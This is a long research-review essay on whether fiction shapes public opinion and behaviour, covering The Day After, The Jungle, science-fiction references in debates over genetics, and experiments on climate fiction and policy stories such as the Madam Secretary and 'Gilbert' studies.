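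Reagan was also worried about nuclear war long before he saw the film. In an April 1982 radio address, he said that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War* describes a briefing outline, prepared for him by officials, with an estimate that a massive Soviet attack could kill 80 million Americans if there was no civil defence. After the film he went ahead with deploying new missiles in Europe, and arms talks took more than a year to resume. Overpeck finds that the film had no immediately noticeable effect on his foreign policy.

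Reagan later became keener to talk to the Soviet leaders, but by then he had other reasons. On 18 November he attended a briefing on the plan for responding to a nuclear attack, which he called "a most sobering experience". He wrote the same day that the Soviets were so afraid of being attacked that someone ought to tell them America had no such intention. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2013) show that he reacted to intelligence about Soviet fears during the 1983 war scare by wondering whether the Soviets really saw America as a threat, and said he would like to explore this with them face to face. The film may also have contributed, but the diary is poor evidence that it changed what he did, though good evidence that it upset him.

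Ordinary viewers are easier to study, because researchers questioned people before and after the broadcast. In *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) used random national telephone surveys on the evening of the broadcast and found that the film did not transform opinions on nuclear war or armaments, or set off a new campaign against nuclear weapons. The one surprise was a rise in support for Reagan. Overpeck cites a poll in which support for a nuclear freeze, a halt to the growth of nuclear arsenals, stayed the same. Support had little room to grow, since as many as eight in ten respondents had already backed a freeze in 1982 polls.

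In 1987 ABC showed *Amerika*, a series about life in the United States under Soviet domination, and its opponents expected it to shift opinion. A commentary from the think tank EPPC (1987) reports a survey of people before and after the series. The share who thought military spending was too high fell from 45% to 42%, and the share who thought it was too low stayed at 15%.

Yet *The Day After* did have effects that researchers who asked only about policy would have missed. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, questioned people at home two weeks before the broadcast, then questioned them again afterwards. After the broadcast, they thought more about nuclear war and rated their chances of surviving one lower. They also had less faith that their own political actions could help prevent a war, which is close to a loss of political efficacy. Even so, they were more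 likely to say they intended to act against nuclear weapons, especially if they had watched the film.

Many of the changes also appeared in people who had not seen the film. Schofield and Pavelchak attribute this to the enormous controversy around it. Members of one campaign group, Physicians for Social Responsibility, appeared on more than 150 television programmes and 100 radio programmes in the day before and after the broadcast. Simply comparing viewers with non-viewers would therefore understate the effect of the whole event, because the non-viewers had been exposed to most of it. But other news could also have changed both groups, such as the Soviet Union's walkout from talks on missiles in Europe three days after the broadcast.

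People who already had firm views seem to have used the film to confirm them. Overpeck describes a television news programme that followed two families, one in favour of deterrence and one in favour of a freeze. The first family called the film propaganda, and the second called it a slap in the face for complacent people. Both thought it opposed deterrence, but neither could name a specific part they agreed or disagreed with.

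David Gergen, the White House communications director, complained that the film showed what would happen in a nuclear war but not how to prevent one. He was defending the administration, but his point about public understanding is fair. Watching Kansas City burn doesn't teach viewers how a nuclear freeze would work, or how anyone would check that the Soviets were complying. In 1982, about as many Americans doubted that the Soviets would honour a freeze as supported one.

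### The lesson readers choose

Upton Sinclair wrote *The Jungle* (1906) to expose the treatment of immigrant workers in the Chicago meatpacking industry and to win readers over to socialism. Readers paid more attention to what was in their meat. "I aimed at the public's heart," Sinclair wrote, "and by accident I hit it in the stomach." Within months of the book's publication, Congress had passed laws on meat inspection and on the purity of food and drugs, but the workers gained very little.

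Sinclair's novel does better on the test than "The Battle of Dorking". The public reacted quickly to conditions that most readers had known little about, and President Theodore Roosevelt sent investigators to Chicago, who confirmed much of what Sinclair had described. (*When can Fiction Change the World?* repeats the story that Roosevelt could no longer face his breakfast sausage, but again qualifies it with "supposedly".) However, campaigners had been pressing for a food law for years, so legislators had proposals ready when the scandal broke. They had no comparable proposals on wages and working hours, and the meat also endangered readers personally.

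A story may change a debate, but not in the way its author wanted. Readers of *The Jungle* supported a new law but did not take up Sinclair's argument about labour, so whether the novel succeeded depends on which of these outcomes is being judged.

### Frankenstein and Brave New World

Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) is about a scientist who makes a living creature and abandons it. Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) imagines a state that breeds people in bottles for fixed social classes. Both titles have become shorthand in arguments over genetic engineering and reproduction. From the late 1990s, British newspapers called genetically modified (GM) crops "Frankenstein foods". Scientists often took such phrases as evidence that fiction was frightening the public.

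Hughes and Kitzinger (2008), in *Science fiction fears?*, studied how people use science fiction in conversation. They ran 20 focus groups in England and Wales, with 133 participants, on GM crops, stem cell research and cloning, and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules). Participants named more than 40 books and films. The technology that they most associated with fiction worried them least, which suggests that fiction was not the main source of their fear.

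| Technology | UK press articles referring to fiction | Fiction in the focus groups | Worry in the focus groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM crops | 9% | Few examples, even when asked | Most |
| Stem cells and cloning | 13% (human genetics) | Many examples, alongside news | Intermediate |
| Nanotechnology | 26% | Often the first thing people recalled | Least |

Three technologies are too few to establish a general rule, and they differ in many other ways. For example, people eat food every day, but most participants had barely heard of nanotechnology. Still, the comparison is evidence against the simple claim that more science fiction means more fear.

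People's comments about GM crops point to other causes. They talked about large companies, the lack of public consultation and earlier food scandals such as mad cow disease. When someone in one group brought up *The Day of the Triffids*, John Wyndham's novel about walking killer plants, another participant said he was scared of a multinational's profits and its hold over farmers who had to buy its chemicals. A woman found "Frankenfoods" funny because it made her think of monster carrots chasing people down the street, and she felt the word made opponents of GM food look silly.

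Frankenstein came up in about half the groups, most vividly in connection with human cloning. People used the name to say that scientists are arrogant or are meddling with nature, rather than to recall the plot. They used *Brave New World* in a similar way. One interviewee said that cloning and stem cell research immediately made her think of people bred for set roles, without a choice. That is a real political objection, and someone can hold it without believing Huxley's technology is feasible.

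Some participants did get their facts from films. One group had never heard of stem cell research and imagined that a human clone would be the same age as the original and would think, speak and even blink in the same way. After the researcher explained the science, the group concluded that fiction had misled them and asked for scientists to educate people like them. Hughes and Kitzinger found this level of confusion in only one of the 20 groups. Mistakes in the other groups were often optimistic, such as the belief that stem cells had already made face transplants possible. People also cited *Star Trek* as proof that good inventions come true.

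Focus groups are a weak way to measure fiction's influence because people are reluctant to admit to strangers that a horror film shaped their opinion of medical research. Most participants presented themselves as able to tell fact from fiction. Hughes and Kitzinger recognise this problem, and they examined how participants used fiction in their arguments as well as what they said about its influence. Their method works well for studying what a reference to Frankenstein means in a conversation, but it can't establish what participants would have thought if they had never heard of Frankenstein.

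Felix's *Frankenscience versus the world* (2011), an article in a student newspaper, mentions a study in which readers of Michael Crichton's *Prey*, a novel about a murderous swarm of nanoparticles, viewed nanotechnology more positively than people who had not read it. People who enjoy technology probably choose such novels more often, so the difference is weak evidence that reading the book improved anyone's view of nanotechnology.

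In *Fictional scenarios, real concerns*, Eichmeier, Bao and colleagues (2023) report a survey of 1,600 US adults conducted between December 2016 and January 2017. They asked how much attention people paid to science fiction films and television programmes and what they thought of human genome editing, but did not ask about novels. They adjusted for differences in age, education, religion, political ideology, scientific knowledge and attention to news, among other things.

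People who paid more attention to science fiction saw both more benefit and more risk. Each additional standard deviation of attention was associated with 0.17 standard deviations more perceived benefit and 0.08 more perceived risk, or about 0.2 and 0.1 points on the seven-point scales. Both associations are small. The benefit questions covered outcomes such as curing disease, and the risk questions covered unintended health problems, discrimination, inequality and giving some people too much power.

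Eichmeier and colleagues measured concern separately, by asking whether genome editing "messes with nature", lets humans "play God" or involves too many unknowns to be safe. People express these same objections by mentioning Frankenstein. Attention to science fiction had no overall association with these concerns, but it was associated with more concern among liberals, who were generally less concerned, and with less concern among conservatives.

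Cultivation theory would predict this narrowing of differences if people of all political views were absorbing the same picture from the screen. But the survey questioned everyone only once, so it can't show that people watched the films before forming their views. Conservatives who like science fiction may have differed from other conservatives to begin with. The survey is useful as a description of who thinks what, but it gives little support to the idea that science fiction makes people hostile to genetics.

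### The "sci-fi alibi"

For *Questioning the sci-fi alibi* (2010), Jenny Kitzinger interviewed scientists and policymakers and analysed official documents and media reports. She found them blaming "science fiction-induced fears" for public resistance to new technologies, often without much evidence. Blaming a film for people's objections to cloning, for example, lets them avoid questions about who will own or regulate the technology. Kitzinger argues that this explanation also supports the assumption that only scientists have a correct view of the future.

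Her objection is strong where officials' only evidence is the word "Frankenstein" in a headline or a conversation. People in the focus groups used the word for several purposes, including to laugh at the fears it is supposed to cause. Fiction may still create some unfounded fears. The group who pictured clones as instant adult copies had drawn their idea of human cloning from films. An observer could mistake such an error for a reasonable concern, or make the opposite mistake just as easily. Critics who blame the Terminator for public fear of AI are also claiming that fiction caused a fear, and their claim needs the same kind of evidence.

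Researchers could tell the two readings apart by correcting the fictional error. They could take people who are worried about cloning, explain to some of them, chosen at random, that a clone starts life as a baby and grows up as a separate person, and compare how much worry falls in each group. If the explanation reduces worry a good deal, the film's mistake was supporting it. If people accept the correction but still worry about companies and regulators, the officials have misread them. Researchers could instead tell a third group how the law restricts cloning, which should reassure people whose real concern is control.

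Researchers could also question the same people before and after a major film's release, as Schofield and Pavelchak did, and ask about specific dangers in the plot as well as about science in general. If the film caused a fear, that fear should appear after the release and concern the dangers the film shows. People who already had these worries months earlier may well mention the film afterwards, but only as an example.

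Comparing countries is an easier way to check whether films shaped public opinion. British and American audiences watch many of the same films, yet GM food met far more resistance in Britain. Shared films cannot easily explain that difference, but mad cow disease might, because it had recently damaged British trust in official assurances about food.

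## Climate fiction and concern about climate change

Researchers can easily give one group of people a story about climate change and another group a story about something else, whereas they can't observe how 1983 would have gone without *The Day After*. Critics had praised the power of climate fiction for years before Schneider-Mayerson, Gustafson and colleagues (2020) reported the first such experiment with readers, in *Environmental Literature as Persuasion*.

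### Two short stories

The experiment used two published short stories. Weber (2024), in *Does Climate Fiction (and Filmmaking) Work?*, reports that the researchers recruited more than 2,000 people across the United States. In Paolo Bacigalupi's "The Tamarisk Hunter", a man scrapes a living in a dried-out American Southwest of the future. Helen Simpson's "In-Flight Entertainment" is set in the present. In Weber's summary, a businessman sceptical about global warming discusses it with a climate scientist during a flight, and a fellow passenger has a heart attack. A comparison group read a David Foster Wallace story with no environmental theme.

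The researchers included only people who were "Concerned" or "Cautious" about global warming, according to Empirical Ecocriticism's *Article on the First Experimental Test of the Effects of Reading Climate Fiction*. These are the two groups just below "Alarmed" in the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication's classification, which sorts Americans into six groups ending with "Dismissive". Grist reports that the participants were also interested in reading fiction. They therefore had room to become more worried and no strong reason to reject the stories. The results provide little evidence about people who deny that the climate is changing, or about the already worried readers who tend to choose climate novels.

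Immediately after reading, both climate groups were more worried about climate change than the comparison group. According to Schneider-Mayerson's *Does Climate Fiction Make a Difference?*, readers became more likely to think that climate change would harm them personally and harm future generations, gave it a higher priority, and expected it to cause more droughts, poverty and refugees. The published abstract calls these effects small, while Schneider-Mayerson later described them as small to medium.

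Nearly all of these answers concern worry or risk perception, not whether readers could explain how, say, drought drives people from their homes.

The two stories had similar effects, which surprised Schneider-Mayerson because one shows a ruined future and the other a conversation on a plane. This may mean that quite different kinds of climate fiction work, but the effects would also be similar if both stories mainly reminded people of climate change just before they answered a questionnaire about it. A one-page leaflet might have had the same effect, and comparing the climate stories with an unrelated story can't rule that out.

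A month later the researchers questioned the same people again, and the effects were no longer statistically significant.

### A television episode

*Climate Fiction, Real Impact* reports a more encouraging result from a randomized trial. The researchers showed people a climate episode of *Madam Secretary*, a US television drama about a fictional secretary of state. In the episode, a "super typhoon" threatens the island nation of Nauru, and the secretary's team has to evacuate and permanently resettle the whole population. The trial's 1,014 participants answered questions before viewing, immediately afterwards, 3 to 5 days later and 7 to 10 days later.

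The episode increased belief in climate change and support for government action, among other outcomes. The effects tended to shrink over the following days, but many were still detectable in the last survey. Tiwathia, Thulin and colleagues say in *Small Screen, Big Impact*, a summary from the conservation organisation Rare, that many of the shifts persisted "even two weeks after viewing". This overstates the result, because the last survey took place 7 to 10 days after viewing.

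It is tempting to conclude that television has lasting effects and short stories do not. The two experiments stopped at different times, however, and a single rate of forgetting could produce both results. Suppose that either story raises concern by 0.3 sd at first and that half of the remaining effect disappears every 14 days. After *t* days, the effect is

0.3 × (1/2)^(*t*/14) sd.

That gives an effect of 0.18 sd after 10 days and 0.07 sd after 30. With about 500 people in each group, researchers would usually detect the first effect and miss the second. These figures are invented, and a slower rate of forgetting for television would fit the results just as well. The experiments are consistent with each other, but they cannot show which medium's effect lasts longer.

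The studies also cannot show whether film or text has the larger initial effect. The episode and the short stories differ in plot and length as well as medium, and the researchers recruited different people and asked different questions. To isolate the effect of the medium, researchers would have to present the same story as text to some people and as film to others, then question everyone on the same days. The *Madam Secretary* trial has the advantage of measuring opinions before viewing and three times afterwards. A study with a single follow-up can show that an effect has faded, but not how quickly.

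In the wider research on stories, it is also unclear how long effects last. Rahmani and colleagues found an average effect of 0.27 standard deviations when researchers questioned people immediately and 0.20 when they waited more than a day. The difference was not statistically significant, but the two figures come largely from different experiments, with different stories and audiences, so the decline within single studies is better evidence of whether effects persist.

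### Fear and hope

Much climate fiction is frightening, and people who study climate communication disagree about whether that helps. Fear can move people to avoid a danger, but it can also make them feel that the danger is too big to do anything about. Hopeful stories might give readers something to work towards, or might reassure them that somebody else is dealing with the problem.

According to the Extended Parallel Process Model, a theory from health psychology, frightened people who believe they can reduce a danger will try to do so, while those who feel powerless will try to reduce their fear instead, perhaps by denying the danger. A story that frightens readers and also shows them how they can reduce the danger should then work better than one that only frightens them.

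*The role of hope and fear in the impact of climate fiction* (Malecki, Schneider-Mayerson and colleagues, 2024) compared the effects of fearful ("dystopian"), hopeful ("utopian") and mixed ("ambitopian") climate fiction on 2,268 people in India and the United States. Mongabay India reports that the material came from Kim Stanley Robinson's novel *The Ministry for the Future* (2020), which begins with a deadly heatwave and then describes policies that bring emissions down. The researchers expected the mixed version to produce the strongest intentions to act.

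In the United States, people who read frightening climate fiction stated stronger intentions to act than people who read the mixed version. Before the results were in, Malecki had predicted in *The impact of Dystopian and Utopian Climate Fiction on Emotions and Attitudes* that frightening fiction alone would leave readers less willing to act than a control group. The American result does not support that prediction. However, the planned sample consisted of people already alarmed or concerned about climate change, and fear might work differently on people who have not thought about it much.

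The mixed version raised both hope and fear in both countries. In India, the researchers also found that it increased intentions indirectly, through these emotions. An indirect effect is the product of two steps. If, for example, the mixed version raises hope by 0.4 sd, and people who are 1 sd more hopeful state intentions that are 0.2 sd stronger, the indirect effect is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 sd. This effect can be positive even if the mixed version does not strengthen intentions overall, because it may also weaken them in another way, such as by making the problem look solved.

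The second step is also only a correlation, and hopeful people may be more willing to act for other reasons. The American comparison between the frightening and mixed versions is therefore better evidence than the Indian indirect effect. Mongabay India nevertheless repeats the failed hypothesis, writing that ambitopian fiction "may be most effective in inspiring action".

Jagadish Thaker, one of the researchers, told Mongabay India that fear is good for getting attention but that people also need to feel able to do something. That may well be true, but a hopeful scene doesn't necessarily make readers feel able to act. They can enjoy a description of a cleaner world in 2050 without knowing how to help bring it about. A better test of Thaker's point would keep the frightening scenes the same and vary whether the characters take actions that readers could take too.

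Hopeful stories may also provoke objections. In *Can you picture it?*, Troy, Norman and colleagues (2024) ran a preregistered experiment with depictions of good climate futures, bad ones and both together. They expected some American adults to find the good futures unrealistic or to dislike the solutions, and their results suggested that counterarguing, or mentally arguing against the message, was an obstacle to the response they wanted. This would help explain why adding hope to a frightening text does not always improve it.

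Troy and colleagues also reviewed earlier experiments on fear in climate messages, most of which did not use fiction. The results were too mixed to support a general rule in favour of either fear or hope. In some experiments, pessimistic messages led to stronger intentions than optimistic ones. In one, frightening and humorous messages worked about equally well, and in another, neither threats nor hope had much effect.

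Children may respond differently from adults. *The Last Bear* (2021), a children's novel by Hannah Gold, is about a girl who befriends a polar bear stranded by melting ice. In *Hope or fear?* (2026), 142 children listened to either hopeful or fearful passages from the book. Their attitudes to climate change did not change, and their intentions to act on it fell slightly, whichever passages they had heard.

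This is weak evidence that climate stories discourage children. All 142 children heard passages about the bear, so nobody knows how their answers would have changed after a story on another subject. Intentions might fall when children answer similar questions twice in one session, particularly if they began by promising a lot. The study found no difference between the hopeful and fearful versions, but this is not strong evidence that they work equally well, because a modest difference could go undetected with about 70 children in each group. The children also reported a variety of emotions after listening, which led the researchers to question whether hope and fear can be studied as separate emotions.

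### Strong feelings and unchanged opinions

Two newer experiments tested forms of fiction that involve the audience more. *Promoting Pro-environmental Beliefs and Behaviour* compared a choose-your-own-story game about a future with a changed climate to a placebo game. In the British study, 72% of people who played the climate game said they had imagined their future selves, compared with 49% of those who played the placebo game. The climate game also increased empathic concern by 0.26 points, and it increased sadness, anxiety, guilt and anger.

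It also made players feel more helpless. Someone who cares more about future people but feels less able to help them could become more or less active, so these emotions alone do not predict what players would do.

The other experiment, *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), did measure what people would do. It tested personalised letters written by AI as if from the future. The letters appeared to make people feel more empathy with future generations, and people with more empathy supported climate policy more and gave more to charity. Yet the letters produced no detectable change in policy support or donations, and fear and motivation to act stayed much the same.

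These findings are compatible. If a letter raises empathy a little, and empathy is only weakly related to giving, the expected change in donations may be too small to detect. Or empathy may not cause donations at all, and generous people may just feel more of it. In either case, a study that measured only empathy would have made the letters look much more effective than they were.

Unlike the letters, the *Madam Secretary* episode increased support for government action. One possible reason is that the episode shows a government dealing with a climate disaster, whereas readers can sympathize with someone in the future without knowing what anyone should do to help. Another is that a professionally made drama is more entertaining than a machine-written letter. Neither experiment can show which explanation, if either, is right.

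### *Don't Look Up*

Unlike experiments, in which researchers choose the audience, surveys can reach people who chose to watch a film at home. *Don't Look Up*, a satire released on Netflix in December 2021, follows two astronomers who cannot get politicians or television presenters to take an approaching comet seriously. The film is a borderline case of climate fiction because it represents climate change through the comet instead of depicting it directly.

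Merry and Payne's *Narrative Transportation and the Persuasive Power of the Film Don't Look Up* uses a nationally representative survey of 2,045 people from April and May 2022. Viewers who had become deeply absorbed in the film held stronger pro-environmental attitudes, and this was true among both Democrats and Republicans. Merry and Payne take this to suggest that absorption in entertainment can shape public opinion.

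The survey cannot show that the film changed anyone's attitudes, because viewers' existing concern about climate change may have caused their absorption in the film. People already worried about climate change will immediately recognise the comet as a symbol of it and may find the astronomers' frustration gripping, while people who think the danger is exaggerated may lose interest.

Absorbed viewers differed from other viewers within both parties, so the association can't be due entirely to Democrats both liking the film and worrying about the climate. This is only slight support for an effect of the film, because Republicans disagree among themselves about climate change, and those who were already worried may have been the ones who enjoyed it.

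The survey's timing is weak evidence of a lasting effect for a similar reason. Respondents answered four or five months after the film's release, much later than the final survey in the *Madam Secretary* trial. Their attitudes would show a long-lasting effect if the film had caused them, but attitudes they already held would still have been there in April whether or not they had watched the film at Christmas.

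So the survey adds information about a real audience and suggests a hypothesis to test in an experiment. It would have been much more informative if the same people had also been questioned before the release, as in Schofield and Pavelchak's study of *The Day After*.

Asking viewers whether climate fiction influenced them does not reliably show that it did. The Norman Lear Center's *Climate Change & Storytelling* reports that viewers of *Extrapolations*, a television series about a future ravaged by climate change, felt that it had shaped their knowledge and attitudes. People can sincerely believe this and be wrong, particularly if they already agreed with the series, so their answers are better evidence that they valued it than that they learned from it.

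### Novels and repeated exposure

Schneider-Mayerson argues that his experiment probably shows the minimum effect of climate fiction, because most people read novels rather than single short stories and also encounter the subject in films, journalism and music. He told Grist that nobody should expect a 20-page story to change a reader's life forever. Readers who spend two weeks on a novel have more time to absorb its message.

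The measured effect may not be a lower limit, although that is a reasonable guess. The experiment recruited people who liked fiction and were open to persuasion, gave them a climate story, and questioned them as soon as they had finished. Outside an experiment, readers are not selected in this way or questioned immediately, and they may skip pages, give up halfway or care more about the love affair than the drought. The effects of audio and screen stories have tended to be smaller in field experiments than in the laboratory, and the same could be true of books.

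None of the experiments described above had participants read a whole climate novel. Those that used *The Ministry for the Future* and *The Last Bear* relied on excerpts. The experiments therefore did not test the claim that novels have larger and longer-lasting effects, though it might be correct.

The argument for repeated exposure is more ambitious. Schneider-Mayerson and colleagues write that if a single work produces small and temporary changes, "a torrent of texts" should produce larger and more lasting ones. Whether this follows depends on how quickly each effect fades and how soon the next story arrives. Take the earlier example, in which each story adds 0.3 sd and half of the effect disappears every 14 days. A person who keeps reading at a steady pace eventually settles into one of these patterns:

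| One climate story every | Effect just after a story (sd) | Effect just before the next (sd) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| 14 days | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 7 days | 1.02 | 0.72 |

Reading a climate story every month raises concern little more than reading just one, because most of each story's effect fades before the next. Weekly reading has a much larger cumulative effect. But the bottom row is hard to believe, because a rise of one standard deviation would move someone of average concern into the most worried sixth of the population. The calculation is based on the 20th story having as much effect as the first. In practice, people may run out of room to become more worried, or get tired of the subject.

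Most readers probably do not encounter climate change in fiction every week. Rice University's *Study finds climate change missing from stories shaping modern culture* describes a 2026 study of short stories in which climate change was largely absent. An earlier study found that its presence in popular films had risen over time, but the trend in short stories was flat. Schneider-Mayerson, who worked on both studies, would like far more stories to mention it. Until they do, researchers who want to know the effects of frequent exposure to such stories will have to arrange it themselves on a small scale.

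*Teaching Climate Change Through Fiction, Data and Lived Experiences* describes a ten-week university course whose teachers measured students' concern about climate change in weeks 1, 6 and 10. Ten weeks of climate fiction is much more than one short story. But students taking a course on climate change may already be concerned about it, and these students also studied climate science and solutions. Any change in their views could have come from the data, the discussions or the news that term.

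A television trial in Indonesia was a cleaner test, though of less exposure. Researchers sent young adults links to four half-hour programmes, each combining an environmental drama with a short discussion, and sent a comparison group an unrelated drama. Shortly afterwards, the first group knew more facts about the environment and gave more support to the government's pledge to stop deforestation. Five months later, some of the extra knowledge remained, but the effect on support for the pledge had almost disappeared. The researchers measured knowledge with a quiz, and choosing the right answer is easier than explaining how deforestation causes floods.

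Testing novels directly would be slow but not especially difficult. Researchers could randomly assign 1,000 people to read either a climate novel or another novel of similar length and popularity, then question them after one, three and six months. A third group could read several climate short stories over the same period, to separate the effect of a long story from that of repeated reminders.

The main difficulty would be that some people wouldn't finish the book. If 60% of people finish the climate novel, and it raises concern by 0.3 sd among them and not at all among the rest, the average effect on the whole group is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 sd. Reporting only the larger effect among those who finished would bring self-selection back into the experiment, because people who finish a long novel about climate change are probably more interested in the subject than people who abandon it.

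## Whether a story can explain climate policy

Most experiments on climate fiction have compared a climate story with an unrelated one, but a few have compared stories with factual accounts. These mostly measured support, donations and other behaviour, and none tested whether a story made people better at explaining a policy. Their results still give some idea of what stories and factsheets can each do that the other can't.

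### A vegan lunch and a scientific report

*Cli-fi videos can increase charitable donations* (2024) reports the most direct comparison, an online experiment by a team based mainly at the London School of Economics. The experiment randomly assigned 1,085 British adults to five groups. One group read 800 to 900 words adapted from a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. Three groups received the same short climate story, one as a text of similar length, one as an audio recording and one as a five-and-a-half-minute animation. The fifth group read a story unrelated to the environment.

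The climate story follows a man called George through an ordinary day. He eats a vegan lunch, remembering that red meat causes a lot of emissions, and signs a petition asking his organisation to aim for net-zero emissions. The unrelated story also describes a day in George's life, but without the environmental parts.

Everyone then rated ten policies, including a carbon tax, a meat tax, more nuclear power and a ban on short domestic flights. To measure individual action, the researchers also asked people how likely they were to make a family picnic meatless and waste-free.

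| Average answer (1 to 7) | Unrelated story | Written climate story | Scientific text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the ten policies | 4.45 | 4.45 | 4.78 |
| Intention to act as an individual | 3.50 | 3.52 | 3.85 |
| Sadness | 2.41 | 2.26 | 4.22 |
| Guilt | 1.95 | 2.14 | 3.61 |
| Happiness | 3.43 | 3.36 | 2.48 |

The scientific text raised policy support by 0.21 sd compared with either story. Average support was the same after the written climate story as after the unrelated story. Both results are imprecise. The scientific text's advantage over the unrelated story could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.40 sd, and with about 217 people in each group, the experiment could have missed an effect of the climate story of nearly 0.2 sd. Sabherwal and Shreedhar, whose earlier study was the model for George's day, had found that their written story did increase support for climate policies.

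Unlike the story, the scientific text gave reasons. It explained, for example, that shifting to foods that need less land could cut emissions and help people adapt. George's story included a similar fact about red meat, but only as a passing memory, and most of it was about what he did and why he cared.

The researchers suggest that each text moved opinion about the kind of solution it presented. They say the scientific text dealt with changes to whole systems, such as energy, while the story dealt with one man's choices. This would explain the result for policy support but not for individual action. If people copy the kind of solution they read about, George's vegan lunch should have made them keener on a meatless picnic, yet only the scientific text did that. The scientific text also discussed lifestyle changes, so the two texts differed less than they would have to for the explanation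 to hold.

Gloom is another possible explanation. The scientific text raised people's sadness, guilt and disappointment by more than a standard deviation, and people in that mood may approve of almost anything that promises to help. However, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found that a video explaining policies changed views on those policies much more than a video about climate damage did. But the materials were quite different, and the British experiment can't separate the effect of the reasons in the text from the effect of the mood it produced.

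The study also can't show that anyone understood the policies better. Its only questions about content were two simple attention checks, and just two participants got both wrong. Participants didn't have to explain how a carbon tax cuts emissions or who would end up paying a meat tax.

George's story, which the researchers wrote themselves, was perhaps not the strongest example of fiction, either. Readers reported being about as absorbed in the adapted IPCC report as in the story. A good novelist might have written a more absorbing story from the same facts.

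The animation had a different effect, increasing donations to an environmental charity. Each participant had earned £1 and could give some of it away. To make the choice real, the researchers picked five people at random, multiplied their sums by 20 and paid out the money. People who had watched the animation gave 47p on average, compared with 39p after the unrelated story, a difference of 0.24 sd. They also felt happier and more hopeful, but their support for climate policies did not detectably change.

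This is moderate evidence that the animation raised donations, and weaker evidence that the animated format was the reason. The test across all four story groups was not statistically significant, and the animation did not do significantly better than the written version of the same story. No group watched an animated version of the scientific text, which might also have raised donations.

### The Inflation Reduction Act and a dog called Gilbert

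A story can accompany an explanation instead of replacing it. In *The narrative of policy change*, Page, Ruebeck and Walsh (2023) tested this combination on about 6,000 Americans soon after Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in US history. The researchers recruited only people who accepted that humans cause climate change and did not know that the government had recently made much progress on it.

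Everyone first watched a short video about rising temperatures and the goals of the Paris Agreement. For a randomly chosen two-thirds, the video also covered the new law's spending and main provisions and showed a graph of its expected effect on emissions. The policies in force in early 2022 would have achieved only half the cuts needed to meet the US target for 2030. Analysts expected the law to deliver 65% of the remaining cuts. A viewer who followed this could work out that the country would get about 83% of the way (50% plus 65% of the other 50%) and would need more policies to cover the rest.

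Half of the people who learned about the law then watched a five-minute animated story. A young woman named Annie loses her dog, Gilbert, in a heatwave. She is angry and has no hope that the government will act, until an elderly man organising a climate march persuades her that citizens in a democracy can demand change. Thousands of people march for Gilbert, television stations across the country broadcast an interview with Annie, and a climate bill passes. The three economists wrote the script themselves, and the production cost about $11,000.

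Learning about the law raised political efficacy by only 0.07 standard deviations, and the story added another 0.51. The story also raised the amount people gave to climate lobbying groups out of a possible $80 prize by $2.88, or 19% of the control group's average of $14.94. Viewers of the story were 4.3 percentage points more likely to click on a map of upcoming climate marches, a 54% increase from a low base.

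The story did not detectably increase attempts to email Congress. About 15% of the control group clicked through to the website for sending an email, and the story could have raised or lowered that share by as much as 2.3 percentage points. This result deserves as much attention as the one for marches. Page and colleagues listed letters to Congress as a main outcome, alongside efficacy and donations, when they registered the trial in *The Inflation Reduction Act and Stories for Political Advocacy*. They added the question about marches partway through, as a secondary outcome, because the story focused so heavily on marching. They registered the change before the second round of data collection, so it was proper, but the 54% rise in clicks on a map comes from a test they had not originally planned.

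The explaining in this experiment came from the factual video. People who saw it knew considerably more about the law at the end of the survey. Those who also saw Annie's story were no more likely to say they had heard of the law, so better memory of it probably doesn't account for the story's other effects. (That is a crude measure of memory, though. Someone can recognise the name of a law and remember nothing about it.)

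The story improved people's understanding of politics only if it was accurate. In the story, marches help to force the government to act. The actual law passed the Senate by a single vote, after long negotiations with one Democratic senator, Joe Manchin. Years of campaigning may well have put climate change on the agenda, but the experiment did not study that. If marches had little to do with the law, viewers came away with more confidence but a less accurate picture of how it passed.

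Viewers' confidence was also rather vague. They agreed much more strongly that the government listens, but their numerical estimates of the effect of public pressure changed only a little. Page and colleagues asked people to estimate the chance that Congress would pass a climate bill if 2% of Americans contacted their representatives, and again if 10% did. The gap between the two answers, which measures how much difference people think public pressure makes, was about 9 percentage points in the control group. The story widened it by 0.9 points.

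One to four days later, the researchers sent most participants another survey from a different researcher's account, presented as a study of political activity in general. Nobody reported noticing the connection, so participants had little reason to give answers that would please the researchers. The story's effect on efficacy had shrunk to 0.2 sd, but viewers still gave more to climate lobbying. They also gave more to other causes, including a statistically significant increase for a group that lobbies for free-market policies. The story seems to have left viewers believing that lobbying works or feeling generous, and neither requires knowing anything about climate policy.

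It is hard to say how much of this came from the fictional form, because the comparison groups answered filler questions or did nothing extra. None watched a factual film making the same claim, that citizens' movements change laws. Such a film might have raised efficacy by 0.4 sd, or hardly at all. The story mentions the campaigns for women's suffrage and civil rights for only about eight seconds, and Page and colleagues doubt that the mention mattered much.

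People who learned about the law from the factual video became slightly less keen on further government action, by 0.11 standard deviations, which the video's makers may not have wanted. This is a sensible response to hearing that the government has just done a lot, even if the video also warned that it was not enough. The story increased support for further action by 0.16 standard deviations.

The study is a chapter of Page's 2024 doctoral thesis, *Essays on the Economics of Climate Action*, and has not yet appeared in a journal. In April 2026, Page's *Working papers* web page listed a revised version as under review. The revised abstract reports the same main effects but puts more emphasis on the finding that news of the law reduced demand for further policy.

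The Associated Press reported in 2026 that President Donald Trump had rolled back government subsidies for green energy. Viewers who remember only that everyone marched for Gilbert can't work out how the rollback affects emissions.

### Smaller studies that disagree

*Stories vs. facts* (Morris, Chrysochou and colleagues, 2019) concluded firmly in favour of stories. It tested the effect of story structure, meaning a character, a setting and a plot, rather than fiction as such. In the first study, 158 people at a Danish university read a story, an informational text with the same content and length, or an unrelated article. The researchers then observed whether they recycled and whether they subscribed to a Greenpeace newsletter. Readers of the story had about twice the odds of doing each as readers of the informational text.

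The doubled odds could be due to chance, because each group had only about 53 people. If 24 people subscribe in one group and 16 in the other, the odds have nearly doubled, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine. Donations also looked higher after the story, by 0.21 standard deviations, but the margin of error ran from −0.18 to 0.59, which includes zero.

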